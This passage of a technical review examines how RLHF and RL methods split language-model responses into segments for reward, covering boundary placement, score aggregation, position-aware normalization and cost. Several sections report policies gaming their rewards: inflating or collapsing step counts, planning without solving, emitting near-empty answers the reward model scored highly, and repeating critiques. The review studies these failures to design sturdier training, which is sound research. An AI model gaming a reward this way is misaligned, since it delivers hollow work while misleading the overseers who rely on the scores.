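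*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) splits responses at turns when a task has them and into equal chunks when it doesn't. A judge model counts how many intermediate results from a reference solution the response has reached, and each segment's reward is the increase in that count. The paper compares scoring four equal chunks with scoring the whole response once on GSM-Infinite, a set of synthetic mathematics problems where a larger $n$ means a longer chain of reasoning.

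| Reward given for | $n = 8$ | $n = 16$ | $n = 24$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Four equal chunks | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Cutting responses into chunks hurt on the easiest problems and helped on the harder ones. The cuts ignore the content of the response, so segments can be useful without following meaning. But badly placed cuts do unusually little harm with this reward. If a cut falls in the middle of deriving a result, the next chunk gets the credit for that result. Fu and colleagues varied the number of segments but not their placement, so their results don't show whether better-placed cuts would have helped more.

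### The same number of cuts in different places

The clearest evidence that place matters comes from Kumar and colleagues' experiment with tool use. Moving the same number of cuts from tool events to random tokens lowered performance by 5.8 points. Removing segments entirely lowered it by only another 1.8 points, so in that setting placing the cuts at tool events helped more than having segments at all.

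*Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) changed only the place of a cut, in a method that involves no training. A language model writes a solution, cuts it at some token and rewrites everything after the cut. A rule based on the model's own probabilities then accepts or rejects the new version, and the process repeats. Earlier work chose the cut at random. Favouring tokens where the entropy has just jumped made a 7-billion-parameter model more accurate on mathematics, programming and science questions.

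Their explanation is that random cuts usually come too late. If a 600-token proof commits to a method at token 30, a random cut has a 5% chance of falling early enough for the model to reconsider that method. They use jumps in entropy because entropy often stays high for several tokens after a decision. A rule based on the level of entropy could pick any of those tokens, but the best place to cut is often where entropy first rises. However, their experiment tests where to reconsider a solution, not how to divide a reward. An earlier cut also means rewriting more text, so the same number of cuts can require more computation.

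*Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) is closer to credit assignment. During training, the policy branches into alternative continuations at uncertain points, and the method computes advantages for the resulting segments. Performance fell when the policy branched at random points instead. Moving the branching points changes both the segments and the text the policy explores, so either could have caused the drop.

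Other results suggest that the place of a cut matters little. Chai and colleagues' macro actions of random length did about as well as those of fixed length, and better than those set by the two text-based rules. Moving the points at which Liu and colleagues' reward models scored a solution changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Segment length might explain why the place of a cut mattered so much for Kumar and colleagues and so little for Chai and colleagues. With a cut every five tokens, every decision is close to a boundary, so moving the cuts changes little. If a response has only three or four segments, a badly placed cut can put a good decision and a bad one in the same segment. However, the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure that segment length is the reason.

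### What carries over to preference rewards

The claim that segments need not be complete in meaning is the least transferable to RLHF. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, the policy can finish a solution from any token, even in the middle of a number, and a program checks the answer, so the estimated success rate is noisy but unbiased wherever the cut falls. A preference reward model has to score the unfinished text itself, and its accuracy may depend on where the text stops. The paper leaves RLHF to future work.

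The argument about wasted completions doesn't apply here either. Each extra boundary in that method requires nine more completions. A reward model that processes text from left to right produces a score at every token in one pass, so extra boundaries add almost no computation.

The argument from decisions applies to only some preferences. Changing "hot" to "cold" in the bread answer makes a claim false, much as one wrong digit makes a calculation wrong. But a condescending tone or a padded explanation builds up over many words, so no single token decides it.

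Rewards for correct answers can also fail to penalize mistakes that a reader would notice. The line about pine trees had an advantage near zero because the policy was almost certain to write it. The line is still wrong, so a preference reward model should give it a low score. A rule that cuts only at uncertain tokens could leave a mistake like this in the same segment as sound text.

### A test with matched counts

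To isolate place, researchers could train reward models on segments that match in number and length but start at different tokens. A simple control is to take the segments a rule produces and shuffle their lengths within each response. With a cutoff of 2.25, the entropy rule divides the bread answer into segments of 6, 11, 3 and 10 tokens. One possible shuffle is 10, 3, 11 and 6:

| Cuts | Result |
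|---|---|
| Entropy rule | Your yeast was probably dead. / Very hot water kills it, and so does age. / Next time, / stir it into warm water and wait for foam. |
| Shuffled lengths | Your yeast was probably dead. Very hot water kills / it, and / so does age. Next time, stir it into warm / water and wait for foam. |

*SOMBRERO* (2026) uses a similar control for a model that groups raw bytes into chunks. It shifts the whole pattern of boundaries along the text to check that the real boundaries fall on unpredictable bytes more often than they would by chance.

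The experiment could also measure the effect of the number of cuts by comparing entropy cuts with shuffled ones at three densities, such as one cut per 10, 20 and 40 tokens. That would take six reward models, each used to train a policy. If only the number matters, entropy and shuffled cuts should do equally well at each density, even if some densities work better than others. If place matters more in longer segments, the advantage of entropy cuts should grow as the density falls.

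The segmenter would have to cut at a fixed share of each response's tokens, because a fixed entropy cutoff doesn't keep the number of cuts constant. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) notes that entropy falls as a policy grows more confident, so fewer tokens exceed a fixed cutoff. Taking entropies from a frozen SFT model, as Yin and colleagues do, removes only part of this drift, since the policy may also learn to write more predictable text.

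Random cuts can also be used to check a segmenter before any training, with little compute. In *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026), agents mark the boundaries between phases of their own work. A rule that cut whenever the agent ran a software test matched these boundaries no better than random cuts did. Another segmenter found 24 of the boundaries, but it had to propose 62 cuts to do so.

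The main experiment would need far more prompts than usual. With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a comparison of two win rates near 50% can reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, and Kumar and colleagues found a smaller difference than that between cuts at tool events and random cuts. Detecting a two-point difference could take about 10,000 prompts and several training runs for each kind of cut.

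## Which boundaries keep training stable?

An experimenter can hold the number of cuts constant, but a policy in training can change it by writing more text or by wording the same content so that it falls into more segments. Whether this raises the policy's reward depends on how the training method combines the segment scores. Yin and colleagues combine them one way to train the reward model and another way to train the policy.

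### Averages for the reward model, sums for the policy

Their reward model learns from the average of a response's segment scores. PPO maximizes the total reward, so the policy learns from the sum. The two can disagree about which response is better:

| Average segment score | Segments | Score in reward model training | Total reward in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
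| −0.5 | 10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| −0.5 | 20 | −0.5 | −10 |

The reward model rates the first two responses as equally good, but the policy receives twice as much reward for the second. When scores are negative, the policy instead gets a higher reward by producing fewer segments. Scoring segments with a whole-response reward model resulted in 691-character answers, which may be an example of this.

Two reward models can fit the preference data equally well, yet one can push the policy toward longer responses and the other toward shorter ones. Adding a constant $c$ to every segment score raises the average score of both responses in a pair by $c$, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same, but the total reward in PPO changes by $Kc$ for a response with $K$ segments. The KL penalty discourages long responses only weakly. Its coefficient in these experiments was 0.01, so if the KL divergence averages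 0.1 per token, an extra segment of 15 tokens adds a penalty of 0.015.

Segmenters differ in how easily a policy could increase the count:

| Segmenter | How to get more segments from the same content |
|---|---|
| Whole response | Impossible |
| Single tokens or fixed windows | Use more tokens |
| Sentences | Write shorter sentences |
| Punctuation | Add commas, colons and line breaks |
| Entropy, from a fixed SFT model | Use wording that leaves the SFT model unsure what comes next |

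A policy can probably learn to add commas more easily than it can learn to keep the SFT model uncertain. The entropy rule also gives little credit for padding an answer with repetition, because repeated sentences tend to merge into one segment. But the KL penalty doesn't fully protect the entropy rule. It penalizes the policy for choosing tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the SFT model does, and a policy can reach a position where the SFT model is uncertain and still choose its next token with the same probabilities as the SFT model.

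Rewarding the plain change in prefix score removes the incentive, because the changes add up to the same total however many cuts there are.

### Did more segments lead to longer answers?

Yin and colleagues report the average length of each policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, in characters:

| Unit scored | Phi3-mini Instruct | Phi3.1-mini, SFT version | Llama 3 8B, SFT version |
|---|---|---|---|
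| Before training | 1,473 | 1,271 | 1,221 |
| Token | 1,940 | 1,687 | 1,744 |
| Whole response | 2,164 | 1,542 | 2,218 |
| Entropy segment | 2,257 | 1,795 | 2,264 |
| Punctuation segment | 2,626 | not tested | not tested |

Answer length did not consistently rise or fall with segment size. Using single tokens as segments produced the shortest answers of any trained policy on two of the three models. If extra segments always earned extra reward, these answers should have been the longest, because single tokens give the most segments. Using the whole response as one segment never produced the longest answers, so larger segments do not always lead to longer answers either.

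Much of the growth in response length occurs even without segments. On Phi3-mini, training with one score per response added 691 characters, 60% of the 1,153 added by rewarding segments split at punctuation. A reward model that gives long answers higher scores would cause this growth with any scoring unit.

The incentive to add segments could explain the remaining gap between punctuation and the whole response, but so could higher average scores from the punctuation model, or chance, since each figure comes from one policy. Comparing the number of punctuation marks per 100 words before and after training would help separate these explanations. If the number rose, the policy was probably adding segment boundaries as well as text.

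The effect of the reward unit on answer length also depends on the benchmark. With Llama 3 8B, token rewards led to shorter answers than the whole-response reward on AlpacaEval but longer ones on Arena-Hard (622 tokens against 513). Length also depends on more than the total reward, since giving each segment's reward once, instead of splitting it over the segment's tokens, made answers longer without changing the total.

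### How policies have exploited step counts

Clearer evidence comes from mathematics, where policies have changed the number of steps to earn more reward. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to put each step of a solution between tags, so the policy placed its own boundaries. A process reward model then judged the steps.

One of their rewards combined the share of correct steps with a verdict on the whole solution. If $k$ of $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 for a favourable verdict and 0 otherwise, the reward is

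$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

The policy learned to divide simple arithmetic into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Extra easy steps raise the average because each mistake counts for less. With one wrong step, the first term is 0.379 for 19 steps and 0.390 for 39. The algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation among solutions to the same problem, so if all the solutions get the same verdict, even small differences in the first term determine the whole advantage.

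A second reward caused the opposite behaviour: the policy learned to put entire solutions inside a single pair of tags. This reward gave each correct step $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of steps, and credited every token with the sum of the rewards from its own step to the end. Before normalization, the first step's tokens in a ten-step solution with no mistakes get a total of 1, and the last step's tokens get 0.1. If the same solution is written as one step, every token gets 1.

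In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the run collapsed at training step 25 when the policy maximized the sum of its step scores. By training step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%. When the return depended mainly on the lowest step score, the run stayed stable for over 200 training steps and accuracy reached 49.3%.

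One proposed reason that summing step scores destabilizes training is that the range of the sum grows with the number of steps. If each score lies between 0 and 1, the total for 20 steps can range from 0 to 20, while the minimum still lies between 0 and 1. Steps that planned a solution also scored higher than steps that carried it out, and the policy learned to plan without solving anything. An RLHF policy could similarly learn to repeat whichever kind of sentence scores best.

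Taking the minimum can favor answers with fewer segments, because an extra segment can lower the minimum but never raise it. After 270 training steps, the policy began to write "Thank you." or nothing at all, and the reward model gave these answers high scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute the high scores to the reward model reading from left to right, which means its score for an opening can't reflect whether anything follows. Adding verifiable rewards for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%.

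The baseline can also give the policy an incentive to write fewer steps. In one experiment, the average step reward was subtracted from every step. If two solutions each have a total reward of 1 and the average step reward is 0.2, a three-step solution keeps 0.4 after the subtraction, while a ten-step solution ends up at −1. The policy learned to write a single, extremely long step.

Each way of combining scores therefore rewards a different change in the number of segments:

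| Scores combined by | An extra segment raises the reward if | Exploitation observed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Its score is positive | Planning without solving |
| Average | Its score is above the current average | Many trivial steps |
| Minimum | Never | Nearly empty answers |
| Plain change in prefix score | The response's final score rises | None in these studies |

The same problem arises when a model writes critiques instead of solutions. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a reward model received a higher reward for covering more of the points humans made, and it learned to write too many critiques. A metric that also penalized unmatched points delayed the problem, but with longer training the model repeated identical critiques.

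None of these experiments trained a segment-level reward model on preferences, and they gave the policy more control over segment boundaries than the entropy rule does, since a policy can add or remove tags directly. They are still a good reason to log the number of segments per 100 tokens during RLHF, to distinguish changes in segmentation from changes in length.

### Why scores need adjusting for position

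RLHF software usually normalizes each response's reward by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation of rewards from a sample of earlier responses. Yin and colleagues found that openings, such as greetings, tend to score lower than later segments because they contain little information. Subtracting the same average from every segment therefore makes the openings' rewards strongly negative, and the policy learns to leave openings out. The paper describes the resulting model as impolite.

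Their solution is to compare each segment with others at a similar position. They drew 60,000 examples from the preference data, scored every segment and recorded its relative position $p = k/K$, so the second of ten segments has $p = 0.2$. They then fitted the mean and standard deviation of the scores as straight lines in $\ln p$, using a form of regression that limits the influence of outliers:

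$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \ln p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \ln p + b_\sigma$$

The normalized reward is

$$\tilde r_k = \frac{r_k - \text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)}$$

The logarithm lets the average change quickly near the start of a response and slowly after that. Suppose $\text{Mean}(p) = 1 + 0.5 \ln p$ and the standard deviation is 1 throughout. In a ten-segment response, the expected score is −0.15 for the first segment and 1 for the last, with an average of 0.60. An opening greeting that scores 0 gets −0.60 if the overall average is subtracted, but +0.15 if the expected score for the first segment is subtracted instead.

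This choice had a large effect on Phi3-mini. All four policies in the table used entropy segments with a cutoff of 1.75.

| Normalization | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Average characters | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.64% | 2,446 | 29.9% |
| Mean and spread of all segments | 17.34% | 2,420 | 31.3% |
| Mean and spread of final segments | 20.30% | 2,551 | 29.2% |
| Regression on position | 31.05% | 2,257 | 34.0% |

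With any of the three simpler schemes, entropy segments gave a length-controlled win rate close to the model's 18.89% before training and well below the 27.05% of the whole-response reward. The regression added at least 10.7 percentage points over these schemes, about twice the largest gap between entropy segments and any other unit. Normalization therefore mattered more in these experiments than the choice of boundary.

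The comparison between segmenters is harder to interpret because it is unclear whether Yin and colleagues also used position-aware normalization for the punctuation and token rewards. They tuned their baselines to make the comparison fair, but if they didn't normalize those rewards this way, part of the lead of entropy-based segmentation comes from the normalizer.

The regression weakens the incentive to add segments but doesn't remove it. A response that is average at every position now gets a total reward of about 0 whatever its length, but one that scores 0.5 above average on each segment still gets 5 with ten segments and 10 with twenty. The regression is fit only once, before PPO starts. As the policy improves, its scores should rise above the old averages, and adding segments should again raise the total reward. Refitting the regression during training would limit this.

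A standard deviation modeled as a straight line in $\ln p$ can also turn negative in very long responses. If it is $1 + 0.2 \ln p$, it is negative for the first segment of any response with more than 148 segments, which would reverse the sign of that segment's reward. The answers in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens, so at 10 to 22 tokens per segment they were unlikely to have that many segments. Reasoning traces could easily have more, and a lower limit on the standard deviation would prevent the error.

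### Fixed and moving boundaries

Instead of a fixed SFT model, the policy's own uncertainty could set the cuts, but that uncertainty changes as the policy learns.

A policy's entropy usually falls during RL training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose average entropy dropped from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces such collapses mainly to tokens with positive advantages. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives that reinforcing an already likely token concentrates the probabilities further, while reinforcing an unlikely one can spread them out. Most sampled tokens are likely ones, so rewarding them tends to reduce entropy.

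Alignment training has a similar effect. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) compares base models with aligned ones and finds that the effective number of choices for the next token is typically two to five times smaller after alignment. Halving the number of choices lowers entropy by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and dividing it by five lowers entropy by $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$. Subtracting these amounts from every entropy in the bread answer, with the cutoff still at 1.75, gives:

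| Effective choices | Segments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 | Your yeast was probably dead. / Very hot water kills it, and / so does / age. / Next time, / stir it into warm water and / wait for foam. |
| Halved | 3 | Your yeast was probably dead. / Very hot water kills it, and so does age. / Next time, stir it into warm water and wait for foam. |
| Divided by five | 1 | Your yeast was probably dead. Very hot water kills it, and so does age. Next time, stir it into warm water and wait for foam. |

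The example shows how a fixed cutoff can turn segment rewards into a single reward for the whole response, although entropy wouldn't really fall by the same amount everywhere. If segment scores are summed, merging segments also changes the reward for identical text. With an average score of 0.5 per segment, a response that goes from 20 segments to 10 drops from a total reward of 10 to 5 only because the policy has become more confident, so the policy could get more reward by staying uncertain.

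*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that measures against entropy collapse can cause an entropy explosion, which would split text into ever shorter segments.

During training, the positions of the most uncertain tokens change much less than the level of entropy. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* examined responses from a 14-billion-parameter model after 1,360 training steps. Of the 20% of positions where the trained model had the highest entropy, 86.67% were also in the top 20% for the original model. A rule that cuts at a fixed share of tokens, chosen by highest entropy, would therefore have kept most of its cuts in the same places, even if entropy had fallen everywhere.

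*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* applies such a rule to the current policy's entropies. The paper reports a lower and steadier value-model loss than token-level PPO. Like the smaller advantage norms in MA-RLHF, this is only weak evidence of stability, because the two losses cover different positions. In a better-controlled test, the segments stayed the same and only the probability ratio used for clipping changed. Averaging the ratio over each segment gave 1.9 to 4.8 points higher accuracy on three benchmarks than using a separate ratio for each token.

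Boundaries that shift during training are less risky when they affect only the advantage estimate. Gong and colleagues place boundaries at tokens the policy found unlikely, so a more confident policy gets fewer of them. With $\lambda = 0.95$, going from ten boundaries to five raises the weight of the final reward from 60% to 77%. The advantage estimate gradually becomes more like that of PPO with no decay, but the reward for a correct answer stays the same.

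*GEAR* tried smoothing the entropies by averaging them over eight tokens, with the same cutoff of 1.5, and performance fell. The paper's explanation is that averaging hides brief spikes and delays the cut. Averaging also lowers the peaks, so fewer positions pass the same cutoff, and a fair test of smoothing would need a lower one.

Boundaries can also shift between training the reward model and using it. Yin and colleagues seem to have used the same entropy cutoff for both with Llama, since their description of the training gives 2.0 for the Llama reward model and their settings for PPO with Llama 3 8B also include 2.0. Their list of reward model settings includes a cutoff of 1.75, but that is probably the value for the Phi models only. Training the reward model with 1.75 and running PPO with 2.0 would have been fairly harmless anyway. Every token with an entropy above 2.0 is also above 1.75,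 so the reward model would have scored text only at kinds of boundary it had seen in training.

### Running costs and awkward text

Calculating entropies takes little extra computation when they come from the SFT model's forward pass for the KL penalty. The penalty uses only the probability of the token the policy chose, while entropy depends on the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. With about 128,000 possible tokens, as in Llama 3, storing all these probabilities for a 1,024-token response at four bytes each takes roughly half a gigabyte. Software can avoid this by calculating the entropy a few positions at a time and discarding the probabilities.

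When training has no KL penalty, as with DAPO, the algorithm used in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, there is no reference-model forward pass to reuse, so placing boundaries by a fixed model's entropy would require an extra pass. The policy's own probabilities are already computed, but boundaries based on them would move as the policy changes.

Finding the cuts takes little time once the entropies are known. Chen and colleagues set a separate entropy cutoff for each response and report about 60 seconds of overhead with 512 prompts, eight responses per prompt and around 800 tokens per response. If that is the time for one batch, the overhead is about 15 milliseconds per response, which includes comparing segments between responses.

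The table compares the main segmenters. Several entries about awkward text are predictions based on how the rules work, because nobody has compared the segmenters on all these kinds of text.

| Segmenter | Extra computation | Code and mathematics | Lists | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed windows | Almost none | Splits expressions anywhere | Splits items anywhere | Less text per window if words need more tokens |
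| Punctuation | Almost none | Many false cuts | Cuts inside items as well as between them | Needs each language's marks |
| SaT sentence splitter | A small model, though the largest size lengthened training by a fifth | Untested | May need examples | Trained on 85 |
| Entropy | Little if the SFT model already runs | Few cuts in predictable stretches | Can miss predictable item numbers | More cuts where the model is less sure |
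| Grammatical parser | A separate parser | Meaningless phrases | Poor on items without verbs | Needs a parser for each |
| Language model as segmenter | At least one query per response | Depends on the model | Can return invalid boundaries | Depends on the model |

A punctuation rule that is harmless in prose can distort rewards for code. One answer from Yin and colleagues' trained policy is a Python program that solves quadratic equations. Their rule would cut its line `a, b, c = 1, 5, 6` into five segments and would also split `cmath.sqrt` at the full stop. If segment rewards are summed, such a line could count for more than a full sentence of explanation.

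The entropy rule has the opposite problem, since it can make segments too long. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found that half of a million tokens of mathematical reasoning had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had one above 0.672. A cutoff of 1.75 would leave long stretches uncut, and a single wrong symbol could share its segment with many correct lines. Li and colleagues note that the important information in code completion is concentrated in particular places, so a segment that long could hide it. Lowering the cutoff for code would help, but a conversation that mixes code and prose would then need two cutoffs.

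A fixed cutoff may also treat languages unequally. A model that is weaker in one language will probably be less certain when writing in it, so its answers in that language would be cut into more segments. If segment scores are positive and PPO sums them, those answers would get a higher total reward for the same quality. Cutting at a fixed share of tokens would remove most of this difference, although answers that need more tokens to say the same thing would still have more segments.
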